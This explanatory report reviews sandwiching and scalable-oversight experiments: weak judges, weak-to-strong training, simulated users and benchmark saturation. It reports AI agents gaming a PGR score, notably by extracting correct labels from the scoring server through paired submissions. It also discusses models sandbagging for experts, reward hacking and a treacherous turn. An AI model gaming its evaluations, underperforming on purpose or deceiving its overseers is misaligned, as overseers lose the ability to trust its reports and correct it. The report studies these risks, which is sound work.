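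The study has only five pairs, and its results depend on the prompt. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-35B a simpler judging prompt, debate's advantage shrank but remained significant. The original prompt had inflated that advantage by lowering the consultancy baseline. Both tasks have answers that a computer can check, unlike the research proposals and long projects that motivated the study.

The same protocol produced gains ranging from zero to almost 16 points depending on which models took part, which is the most awkward finding for a measure of progress. A gain therefore depends on the protocol, the critic and the judge together. Model judges do have the advantage that teams can agree to use the same one. Two teams that use the same open-weight model with the same prompts start from nearly the same floor, whereas human floors depend heavily on whom a team recruits.

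### A weaker model as the teacher

A judge's verdicts matter most when developers train a model on them, which none of these experiments did. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied the training in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels could outperform that model, with no conversation between the two. They note that this resembles sandwiching, which uses weak and strong humans.

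Each experiment consists of three training runs:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels, and it then labels a separate set of examples. Its accuracy is the floor.
2. They train a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included. The accuracy of this student is the result.
3. They train the same large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

These three figures give the performance gap recovered (PGR). In a side experiment on image recognition, for example, the weak teacher, AlexNet, was right on 56.6% of images. A much stronger vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones. The PGR is therefore (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.42.

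The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The results varied a lot by task.

| Task | PGR from simply training on weak labels | With an improved method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as science questions and judgments of sentiment | About 0.25 with the smallest teacher and the largest student, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher and the largest student |
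| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the smallest teachers, above 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

On the language tasks, the improvement came from an extra term in the training objective that rewards the student for keeping to its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's. In chess, the researchers used a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one. For the preference task, they first trained the student to reproduce the conversations without the ratings. None of these methods worked on every task.

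Results were worst on the preference task, which measures how well weak supervision can produce a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that today's methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

In one respect, this setup is closer to Cotra's design than the 2022 experiment was. Its third training run, which uses correct labels in place of experts' judgments, supplies the target that Bowman and colleagues lacked. This target is a measured ceiling for the model, so the PGR doesn't depend on guesses about how well doctors or lawyers would do in an exam.

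The floor is less satisfactory because it is the teacher's accuracy, which a large model may already beat without extra training. In chess, some students that learned from much weaker teachers did worse than a model of the same size that continued the game with no extra training. A student like this can have a positive PGR even though the supervision made it worse. On seven of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five solved examples in the prompt as with training on correct labels, which suggests that their knowledge was easy to bring out.

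Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development. To limit the effect of this, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development. In another test, they measured how much the correct labels could help by stopping training when the student did best on them, which nobody could do in real oversight. This raised the PGR on the language tasks by about 0.15.

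Burns and colleagues give two reasons their set-up may be too easy. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because they learn from human writing, so they could imitate their supervisors' mistakes. The students in the experiment had no such practice imitating small models, and larger students reproduced fewer of the teacher's errors. Second, the students had probably met many of the tasks in some form in their training data, whereas superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text. The image experiment partly addresses this concern, since its student had never seen labelled images. Burns and colleagues suggested testing whether a weak model is a fair substitute for a person by letting third-graders supervise the strongest models and comparing the results.

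Bowman's worry applies here in a different form. The student makes mistakes only because its teacher did, and nothing in the training gives it a reason to deceive anyone, so the experiment measures how well a model learns from a noisy signal. This is part of the health-advice problem, but real raters' mistakes may be far more systematic and easier for a model to learn. The experiment also has no protocol for the supervisor to find out more before labelling. Burns and colleagues describe their approach as complementary to scalable oversight, which tries to improve the labels.

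### Agents that optimised the score

The three training runs need no people, so a computer can produce a PGR in hours. That let Anthropic researchers Wen, Qiu and colleagues test, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, whether AI agents could improve the score by themselves. They used two small open-weight models, with Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had the least success.

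Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace and a slightly different starting idea, and they shared results on a forum. A remote server held the correct labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions. After 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97.

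The comparison with the two researchers isn't quite even. Working eight hours a day for a week, they would have put in 112 hours in total, and they were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones. Still, the agents found methods that make better use of what the student already knows. One of these, which has a PGR of 0.93 and needs no correct labels, searches the student's internal activity for a pattern that seems to separate better responses from worse ones. It gives more weight to examples on which this pattern and the teacher agree, then adjusts the student to give the same verdict when the two responses swap places.

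The agents also tried to game the score, in four ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They found shortcuts in the data. On the mathematics task, for example, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so an agent could ignore the teacher.
- They trained many versions of a model with different random starting points, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.
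- They extracted correct labels from the server. An agent submitted its predictions twice with only one answer changed, and the higher score revealed which answer was right. It did this for the examples it was least sure about.
- On the coding task, they wrote tests and ran the programs to see whether they worked, so they needed neither the teacher nor the student.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries and that the hacks don't invalidate the results. The technical report is more cautious about the score. Agents could submit as often as they liked, which effectively turned the test data into development data. A limit on submissions would have suppressed the hacks only if it was as low as about ten in hundreds of hours. The researchers tried to close the loopholes, but the agents found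 others. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, even if the final entry involved no cheating.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, and the coding score was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding, where the student's unaided judgments were much weaker.

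The researchers tried one of the methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which responses people find helpful. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to Wen and colleagues it had scored 0.78. The method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example, and corrects the labels using the student's own preferences. Those preferences were too weak in the production data to be useful. The researchers suspect that they elicited them badly, since they asked the model to name the better response without any reasoning.

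This was a small test of one method on one model, and a better attempt might succeed. Still, within a week the score on the small models rose from 0.23 to almost its maximum, and the researchers found no measurable benefit on the model they wanted to improve. Unlike the unreliable floors and ceilings of human experiments, the three runs define the PGR precisely and are easy to repeat, but a high score on one pair of models mostly shows that somebody has found a method for that pair. Wen and colleagues similarly expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can work on without overfitting, and they recommend testing new methods on entirely new datasets.

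### A model that plays the user

Labels and verdicts leave out the part of sandwiching in which a person has to explain what they want, which one of Bowman's readers had missed. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who ask an AI to build a website but can't specify it in detail or check the code. The paper cites the sandwich design as its way of evaluating a solution.

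Their system breaks the project into a tree of small decisions. For each one, the user chooses or ranks a few options, or says they don't care or don't know. The system uses each answer to revise the remaining questions and finally writes a requirements document describing what the website should do. Zhou and colleagues evaluated this document because it is much easier to assess than a finished program.

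Models play almost every role. The researchers collected information from real websites and had a model turn it into a target document, which represents what the user secretly wants. DeepSeek-R1 simulates the user, with access to the target and instructions to behave like a non-expert. A Qwen model acts as judge and decides which of the target's requirements the new document meets. The alignment score is the share of requirements the document meets, averaged over 37 test cases.

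| Model that writes the document | Coding tool, no questions to the user | Free-form chat with the user | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree had the highest score with all three models. The 54% improvement in the paper's abstract is Gemini's relative gain over free-form chat, the largest of the three models' gains. Gemini did better with no questions than with free-form chat, and the tree's gain over that baseline is 19%. For Claude, the tree's lead over the coding tool is only 0.021, which could easily be chance with 37 cases.

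In the small human check, one hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the document came closer to the target as the person answered more questions. This person worked from requirements the researchers had supplied and didn't try free-form chat for comparison. Human judges rated some of the finished websites, and they too preferred those built with the tree.

To test the simulated user, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers asked human annotators for the next answer in 272 unfinished conversations. The annotators agreed with each other 72.2% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 agreed with them 67.7% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 only with answers on which the annotators had agreed.

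They also report that GPT-5 and Claude couldn't play the part because neither would answer "don't care" or "don't know". This is a concern for artificial sandwiching in general, because a capable model told to act like a layperson still has its knowledge, and an experimenter can't be sure that the model isn't using it. Weaker models, such as those Kenton and colleagues used as judges, avoid this problem because they actually lack the skill.

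The model that scores the documents has a similar weakness. Three models agreed with each other on 87% to 90% of the scoring decisions, but models often make the same mistakes, so this is weak evidence that experts would agree with them. Human annotators considered only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable, which supports the list of requirements but doesn't show that the model applies it correctly.

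Zhou and colleagues define success as a small gap between what non-experts and experts achieve when supervising the same model. But they report no run in which an expert, or a model playing one, steered the system. Their only upper benchmark is a perfect score of 1, which an experienced product manager might not reach with the same questions. The experiment can therefore show that the tree beats a chat, but it can't support the abstract's claim that the tree enables non-experts to produce expert-level documents.

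In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model that asks the questions. They penalized one version whenever the simulated user answered "don't care", a signal that a real non-expert could give. With GPT-5 writing the documents, this raised the average score from 0.616 to 0.629. A second version, also rewarded for matching the target document, scored 0.659. But the target is the expert reference, and expert data is not allowed in sandwiching, so only the first version's gain counts as a sandwiching result.

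### Whether a stand-in is good enough

No single experiment here replaces only the non-expert. The substitutions also change what the supervisor does and what the result is compared with.

| Design | Supervisor | Can the supervisor question the strong model? | Does the strong model train on the result? | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's proposal | People who lack the skill | Yes | Yes | The same model trained by experts |
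| Weak judge | A less capable model | Yes, in consultancy | No | The answer key, or a judge who has the article |
| Weak teacher | A smaller model trained on correct labels | No | Yes | The same model trained on correct labels |
| Simulated user | A capable model that acts as a layperson | It answers questions | No, only the model that asks the questions does, in some runs | None measured |

The weak teacher setup keeps the training step and the comparison with expert supervision, so it is the best basis for a score, but it leaves out the oversight protocol. The weak judge setup keeps the protocol and uses a judge that really lacks skill, which makes it better for comparing debate with its alternatives. Only the simulated user has a goal to communicate, but it is pretending to be ignorant.

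All three leave out the human failings, such as confirmation bias and prior opinions, that shaped the results with human non-experts. Models have failings too, as gpt-oss-20B did, but nobody has shown that they fail on the same questions as people or for the same reasons.

Bowman saw artificial sandwiching mainly as a quick way to try out techniques before adapting them for people. For many purposes, including this one, a model judge only needs to rank protocols in roughly the same order as human judges would. Collecting 1,200 human answers to five-minute questions would cost an estimated $2,000, so comparing twenty protocols with 1,200 answers each would cost $40,000. Testing all twenty with models first, then only the best two with people, would reduce the cost of human answers to $4,000. For another $4,000, a team could check the models' ranking by also giving people two protocols that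 did badly with models. If people did well with those, the models would have been screening out methods that work.

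## Keeping the model below the experts and in need of oversight

Whether the non-expert is a person or a weaker model, the model under oversight must know more than the non-expert but perform worse than the expert. It must perform worse because it doesn't reliably use what it knows, since supervision can only bring out abilities the model already has.

Sandwiching needs a model that does better than unaided participants but worse than experts. MMLU, one of the two datasets in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, barely met the first condition, because the model on its own only matched the unaided participants, and it met the second only for a while. The expert score of 90% was an estimate, and the answer key contains mistakes. *Lie to Me* (2026) puts the documented error rate at about 6.7%, so someone who knew every answer would score only about 93%. In September 2024, less than two years after the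 experiment, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores of 88.0% for GPT-4o and 92.3% for o1-preview, an early version of a model that reasons at length before it answers. The o1-preview score was above the expert estimate and within about a point of what someone who knew every answer would get.

### GPQA

David Rein and colleagues, including Bowman, released GPQA in November 2023. It has 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and the experts who wrote them tried to make them impossible to answer by searching the web. The team hoped that the dataset's difficulty would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

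Unlike MMLU, GPQA came with measured scores for both experts and non-experts. Two other experts in the field and three skilled people from outside it answered each question. The outsiders could use the web, spent over half an hour per question on average, and could earn large bonuses for correct answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that they still got only 34% right, when guessing would have given them 25%. The experts got 65%.

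That 65% reflects both the experts' skill and the quality of the questions, because an expert can miss a question that is hard or badly written. The GPQA team read the experts' comments and found that in about a quarter of the misses, the expert described making a mistake. Counting those questions as sound raises agreement to 74% (65% plus a quarter of the remaining 35%). Up to 26% of the questions may therefore be faulty, and a model scoring well above 74% on the whole collection is probably learning to predict the writers' errors.

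At release, GPT-4 scored 39%. This was far below the experts, as the design requires, but only 5 points above outsiders with a search engine, which is a small margin for a human sandwiching experiment.

Most later tests use GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. To be included, a question had to be answered correctly by both experts, or by one if the other made a clear mistake. At most one of the three outsiders could get it right. This selection removes many faulty questions, but it also makes the original expert score of 65% meaningless for the subset, because the questions were chosen so that the experts were right on nearly all of them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* still prints the 65% next to its Diamond scores.

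OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a press report in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The drop from nearly 100% shows how much the question selection had inflated the original experts' score, though OpenAI's recruits may also have been less closely matched to the questions.

| Who answered | Year | Accuracy on GPQA Diamond |
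|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 50.6% |
| Experts recruited by OpenAI | 2024 | Just under 70% |
| o1 | 2024 | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 86.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 96.3% |

OpenAI announced o1's result on 12 September 2024, ten months after GPQA came out. Leading models were clearly above the outsiders and clearly below the experts for an even shorter time, perhaps from the spring of 2024 to that September. The questions had cost about $120,000 to collect, not counting Rein's salary. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI, which also runs independent tests of models, has moved it to its archive.

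Memorised answers could have produced some of this rise, since the questions have been public for years. *VeRA* (2026), the source of the Gemini figure, gives some evidence against this. Its method turned the 198 questions into 871 new variants, and 16 models averaged 79.27% on the originals and 79.42% on the variants. However, language models validated the variants' answers, so the paper doesn't treat the comparison as a test of whether models were already familiar with the questions.

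### What happens when the model passes the experts

The gap recovered stops making sense. Suppose a judge uses some protocol to oversee GPT-6 Astra on Diamond and gets 90% of the answers right. With the model alone as the floor and 70% as the expert ceiling, the score is

(90 − 96.3) / (70 − 96.3) ≈ 0.24

The judge has made the answers worse and earned a positive score. A judge who got every question right would earn −0.14.

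One could instead use the answer key as the ceiling, at 100%. The gap between floor and ceiling is then 3.7 points, or about seven questions. By the earlier formula for comparing two protocols, detecting a one-point difference at this level would take roughly 5,600 independent answers per protocol, but the set has only 198 questions.

Some of those seven questions may have wrong answers in the key. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven model runs agreed on the same option against the key for two Diamond questions. A manual check of three suspicious questions found independent support for an error in one, an ambiguity in another and a repeated wrong option in the third. The paper warns that agreement among models is weak evidence, because they may share a gap in knowledge. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), which searches for mislabelled questions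 by comparing the answers of weaker and stronger models, flagged 6 of 165 GPQA questions. Weak models guessed on these six, while strong ones settled on a plausible wrong option. The paper still treats the key as correct, because the subject matter is too hard for non-experts to settle such disputes.

When a strong model disagrees with the answer key, someone has to decide which is right, but the available experts are less accurate than the model. They are now in the non-experts' position, with nobody more expert to check the result. Sandwiching was supposed to let researchers study this problem in advance.

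Cotra discussed this stage in the appendix to her 2021 post. Besides giving both experts and ordinary people the best available assistance, she suggested using hindsight, because recognising a good outcome is usually easier than producing one. For example, researchers could compare a stock-picking model trained by assisted analysts with one trained on which shares rose over the following year. She thought hindsight was acceptable as a check in research but frightening as the only way to train very capable systems, which might tamper with the instruments that record the outcomes. More speculatively, she wanted tools for looking inside models, and proposed trying them first on AlphaGo Zero to see whether professional Go players could learn new ideas from it.

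Another, much easier option is to keep using old models. GPT-4o's score on Diamond will stay below that of OpenAI's experts however well its successors do, and researchers can keep an open-weight model of similar strength for as long as they like. They can then continue to run sandwiching experiments, but the results are less useful as a measure of progress, because nobody knows whether a protocol that works on a model from 2024 also works on the models that developers are about to release.

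### Unable or unreliable

When a model scores below the experts, better oversight can close only part of the gap. Let A be the model's score when simply asked, B its score under the best available supervision, and C the experts' score. Better oversight can recover B − A. The rest, C − B, is ability the model lacks, and no protocol will recover it unless the non-experts supply the knowledge themselves.

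Most experiments measure how the model scores when asked directly and how experts score, but not how the model would score if it reliably used what it knows. In 2022 Anthropic's model scored 57% on MMLU when asked directly, against an estimated 90% for experts. Better prompting without a human partner raised this to 66%, so at least 8 or 9 points of the 33-point gap came from unreliability. The experiment doesn't show how much of the other 24 points came from unreliability and how much from missing knowledge. Participants working with the model scored higher still, but they brought some knowledge of their own, so their gains don't separate the two causes either.

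Weak-to-strong experiments do measure B, because their ceiling is the strong model trained on correct labels. In the image experiment by Burns and colleagues, better supervision could have raised the strong model's score by about 11 points, to a ceiling about 25 points below a perfect score. Using a perfect score as the ceiling would have made the room for better oversight look about three times as large as it was.

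OpenAI's figures for GPQA Diamond allow a rough version of the same division. GPT-4o scored 50.6% with one attempt per question and 56.1% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Voting adds no knowledge, so at least 5.5 points of GPT-4o's shortfall came from inconsistency. For o1, voting added only 0.7 points. Voting can't reveal abilities that a model systematically fails to use, but this small increase suggests that o1 had few easy gains left.

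The larger jump, from GPT-4o's 51% to o1's 77%, is hard to classify. OpenAI credits large-scale reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason productively before answering. If the same training would have done as much for GPT-4o, then most of GPT-4o's shortfall was ability it had but wasn't using. But Bowman and colleagues call a model capable only if a small-to-moderate intervention is enough to make it perform well, and training on this scale hardly qualifies. Their definition gives no clear answer because the classification depends on how much effort one allows before calling the result a new capability.

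Nobody needed non-experts to close this gap. A computer can check the answers to exam questions, so developers can reward correct answers directly. Cotra avoided AlphaGo Zero as a case study for this reason. She also expected companies to pick tasks where imitating people or rewarding an automatic signal is enough, and wanted safety researchers to pick the others. Sandwiching experiments that use exam questions therefore cover the shortfalls that developers are best equipped to remove without sandwiching.

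### Expert annotations as a new reference

Experts who can no longer outscore the model on short answers can still record in detail what is wrong with a piece of reasoning. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference, provides five datasets with such annotations. They contain long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science and coding, and answers to the law, surgery and Lojban questions that Recchia's team had also used with human participants. Experts either confirmed that a solution was correct or marked its errors.

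The annotations allow two tests. In the first, a model decides whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the second, it has to describe the error, and another model checks whether the description matches the expert's. The second test matters for oversight because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and a judge that does this may fail on harder questions. In the GPQA-based set, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at finding the errors.

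The scores below are F1 for the verdicts (the half of macro-F1 for correct solutions) and accuracy for the errors. They are the best results from eight models released between late 2024 and mid-2025.

| Dataset | Verdict: best model | Verdict: expert | Error: best model | Error: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
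| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | n/a | n/a | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

The models had caught up with the experts on most of the datasets before the conference took place. The gap is widest on the medical dataset, but there the models were compared with a single clinician, while several clinicians had produced the reference. Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better. They had no human baseline for the science and mathematics sets, so they used o3 instead, giving it both the correct and the flawed solution and asking it to describe the first error. Even with the correct solution, o3 matched the reference only 79% and 91% of the time, respectively, so where an error occurs is sometimes a matter of opinion.

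Although models had already mastered the new datasets, Recchia and colleagues recommend them for artificial sandwiching, which needs a weak judge and a model of middling strength to oversee. Llama 3.3 70B was the weakest model on several tasks, and at least one other model did clearly better while still falling short of the expert or the best model, so those tasks have all the layers that artificial sandwiching needs. The experts' recorded work remains useful as a reference even when a new model could beat each of the experts. However, a current frontier model can't serve as the middle layer on these datasets.

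They also depend on partly artificial errors. The team prompted models to insert many of the errors, and experts then reviewed or rewrote the results, while the errors in the medical set arose naturally. The extended version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), suggests using adversarial training for future sets, so that the errors resemble those of a system trying to avoid detection.

Another way to keep models below the experts is to discard the questions that models find easy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) draws on GPQA and two harder sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and keeps only questions on which two strong models disagree without being told to, which leaves 620 cases. At least one of the two models must be wrong in each. But the filter also removes every question on which both models make the same mistake, and overseers most need help with those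 because there is no disagreement to alert them. The harder sets may also soon become easy for models. The paper gives a best score of 63.56% on SuperGPQA in late 2025, and scores on GPQA rose from 39% to above expert level in ten months.

### Tasks without an answer key

According to Epoch AI, reasoning tests have traditionally used text-only tasks that are short, easy to grade and within the reach of expert humans. It advises dropping at least one of these properties, but not every choice suits sandwiching.

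Tests that aren't text-only can leave the model below even non-experts. Epoch staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40%, but ordinary people can apparently do this in well under half an hour, so the test can't be used for sandwiching, which needs a model that is better than non-experts. Very long tasks, such as writing a compiler, keep the model between non-experts and experts for longer but make every expert judgment expensive. Tasks beyond any expert, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can verify, can be checked reliably without experts, but a developer can then train directly on the verification.

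That leaves tasks that are hard to grade, which Cotra had wanted from the start. There is some evidence that the models' progress on exams didn't carry over evenly to these tasks. In a 2024 comparison by OpenAI, people preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involve language. Epoch AI suggests relying on institutions in which people already judge each other's work to grade such tasks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Law reviews and short-story competitions could also judge AI systems' work by the criteria they use for people's.

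For sandwiching, a law review would provide the expert check that Bowman and colleagues replaced with an answer key. Non-lawyers could try to get a publishable article out of a model, and the editors would decide whether they had succeeded. There is probably still a lot of room for improvement. The weakness is that the editors' judgments would be imprecise. In the table above, when an argument reached the right verdict, an expert's account of what was wrong with it matched the reference annotation only 26% of the time. Recchia and colleagues took this as a sign that the task may be ambiguous even for skilled programmers. If experts disagree that much about a short argument about a program, a score based on their opinions of a whole article will need many experts per article. Otherwise it will mostly depend on which expert read the article.

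Tasks of this kind would therefore keep sandwiching experiments possible for longer than exam questions would, but their scores are a worse measure of progress.

### What the *Safetywashing* correlations measure

GPQA and QuALITY have also drawn the criticism that they don't measure safety at all. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether common safety benchmarks track anything besides general capability. They worked in three steps:

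1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and used principal component analysis to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation. A model's position on it is its capabilities score.
2. They scored the same models on each safety benchmark.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the models.

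Scores on GPQA and QuALITY correlated with capability at 77.7% and 88.8%, respectively. For comparison, capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The two datasets' correlations with the computing power used in training were about as high, at 77.2% and 91.6%. Ren and colleagues concluded that both datasets are capability benchmarks. They fear that companies will present ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety, and argue that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of getting better answers.

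The figures support the conclusion about the datasets. It would be a problem for sandwiching if they didn't, because the method relies on hard questions that stronger models answer better. A model's score when it answers GPQA by itself is only the baseline for an experiment and doesn't measure oversight. Ren and colleagues didn't run debate, consultancy or any other protocol, so their correlations can't show whether a protocol's benefit merely reflects the model's capability.

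Their analysis of calibration found that the Brier score, which penalises confident errors, correlates at 95.5% with accuracy across language models, so comparing models by it is misleading. But they acknowledge that it may work well for comparing calibration methods on the same model. The same applies to accuracy on GPQA. If two teams try different protocols on one model with the same judges, the difference between their results comes from the protocols, but if one team uses GPT-4 in 2023 and another uses o1 in 2024, most of the difference may be due to the models.

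Cotra's proposal already included this restriction. She didn't count making the model larger, because the aim was to get more out of a model of a given size, so training GPT-4 would not have been an example of the work she wanted. The criticism therefore doesn't affect a well-run sandwiching experiment, but it applies to a series of results in which the model changes from year to year, as it would in any public record of progress.

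A direct test would run one protocol on many models, subtract each model's own score from the result, and check whether the remainder still rises with capability. The debate experiments of Elasky and colleagues are a small start, but their five pairs of models are too few for a correlation.

### Models that behave during the test

So far the model's mistakes have been unintentional. Safety researchers worry more about a model that misleads its supervisors on purpose, but today's models mostly try to answer correctly unless told otherwise, so even OpenTrust does well on them. Experimenters have therefore assigned debaters or consultants to argue for the wrong answer.

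Instructing a model to argue for a false claim tests whether judges can resist a persuasive case for it. But a model told to lie does so on every question, including those where the judge will easily catch it. A strategic model that lied for its own reasons could answer truthfully wherever it expected an expert to check and mislead only where nobody could tell. Sandwiching experiments cannot cover those questions, because they depend on experts being able to check the answers.

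If none of 1,200 checked answers is misleading, the true rate of misleading answers is probably below 0.25%, as long as the checked answers are a fair sample of all the answers the model will give. If the model can tell a test from real use, the sample isn't fair, and the result puts no limit on how often it will mislead people later.

A strategic model could also distort the score by deliberately underperforming. Suppose the floor is 60%, non-experts reach 75% with a protocol, and experts who train the same model could bring it to 90%. The protocol recovers half the gap, for a score of 0.5. If the model underperforms for the experts and reaches only 80%, the score rises to 0.75 even though the non-experts still reach 75%.

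Cotra's post addressed the most serious version of this objection, which concerns the treacherous turn. A model might seem helpful during training because it knows its trainers are watching, then cause catastrophic harm once it is sure they aren't. Critics might say that aligning models that are merely better than crowd workers at giving medical advice won't prepare anyone for this. Cotra agreed this was a weakness. Her projects weren't designed to detect treachery, and she was very uncertain how relevant they would be.

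She argued that the alternatives weren't much better, since only some of the conceptual research aimed directly at a long-term solution to treachery, and it was unclear whether that research would succeed. She also thought that milder forms of treachery would probably appear before full treachery. Researchers with experience of how large models learn could look for domains where the milder forms were likely and study them while the models were still too weak to do great damage. Finally, she thought that a significant part of the risk came from ordinary failures rather than a treacherous turn. Developers might train a model on poor signals or make avoidable mistakes, and practice with sandwiching would help with those failures.

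The first argument is comparative, as she said, so it gives a reason to prefer sandwiching to other research but not to trust a model that has passed the test. The prediction about milder forms has held up in part. While testing o1-preview, OpenAI found instances of reward hacking, where a model gets its reward in a way the developers didn't intend. The agents that Anthropic set to work on weak-to-strong training extracted correct labels from the scoring server. The developers noticed in both cases, so these examples show models gaming a measure but provide little evidence about models that conceal what they are doing.

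The third argument seems the strongest. The health-advice problem, where raters reward whatever sounds right, can occur even if the model isn't scheming, and sandwiching tests for it directly.

To study concealment, researchers can give the experts secret knowledge instead of superior skill. One team trains a model to do something forbidden without being caught, such as deleting a file it has no permission to touch. A second team, which doesn't know what the forbidden act is, tries to discover it using oversight methods. Because the first team knows what it planted, it can score the result exactly, even if the model is better than everyone at the underlying task. The training also gives the model a reason to hide what it does. However, the test only covers kinds of misbehaviour that the first team thought of and managed to train, and a model might conceal a goal it acquired by itself in some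 other way.

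## How often sandwiching was run and why no standard benchmark followed

When Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, she thought this kind of work could take up a constant share of all machine-learning research, perhaps 1% or 5%. A search in late 2026 found four experiments that their researchers called sandwiching or a variant of it, and one hackathon project. None followed her design in full.

### What the search found

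The search consisted of four queries to a collection of preprints, which returned 16 papers, and three to the open web. Bowman and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues each describe their own experiment as sandwiching or a variant. Three other papers discuss the design without claiming to run it, and one cites the 2022 Anthropic paper only for its definition of scalable oversight. The search found no mention of sandwiching in the other nine.

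Seven queries cover only part of the literature, so other runs may well exist. Some researchers also use the design without calling it sandwiching. For example, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people oversee unreliable experts through debate. In a second part of the study, copies of GPT-4o are the judges, and each plays a person with the age, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges.

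Web searches found two more small projects. One came from a scalable oversight hackathon where Gabriel Recchia gave the keynote. The organisers' summary, *automated sandwiching and quantifying human llm cooperation*, lists it among the top entries. In this project, a smaller model asks a larger one structured questions to elicit a true answer, and the score is the share of correct answers.

The other project, *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, is more instructive because it trained a model. It began in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, where Julian Michael mentored it. The task is a simplified version of the party game Codenames. A language model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops when it hits a bad one. The true score is the number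 of good words the program guesses.

The overseers are short programs with deliberate flaws. A negligent overseer ignores some of the bad words, a lazy one skips some of the good words, and a biased one misjudges some of the similarities. The researchers trained Llama 2, a small open-weight model, on the overseers' ratings, either directly or through one of two protocols, neither of which helps with bias. In their form of consultancy, the model lists its clue's target words, so a lazy overseer only has to check those. In the critique protocol, a second model points to a bad word that it claims will come before one of the targets, so a negligent overseer no longer has to search for it.

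With a flawless overseer, direct training reached a true score of about 3.3. Consultancy reached 3.1 and critiques 2.95, both after twice as many training steps. Consultancy and critiques saved the overseer work, taking 4.5 and 2.25 comparisons per clue, compared with almost nine for direct training. When a protocol covered an overseer's flaw, training went exactly as it would have with a flawless overseer, but the researchers point out that this follows from their code. They wrote both the flaws and the remedies, so the match is not evidence about people.

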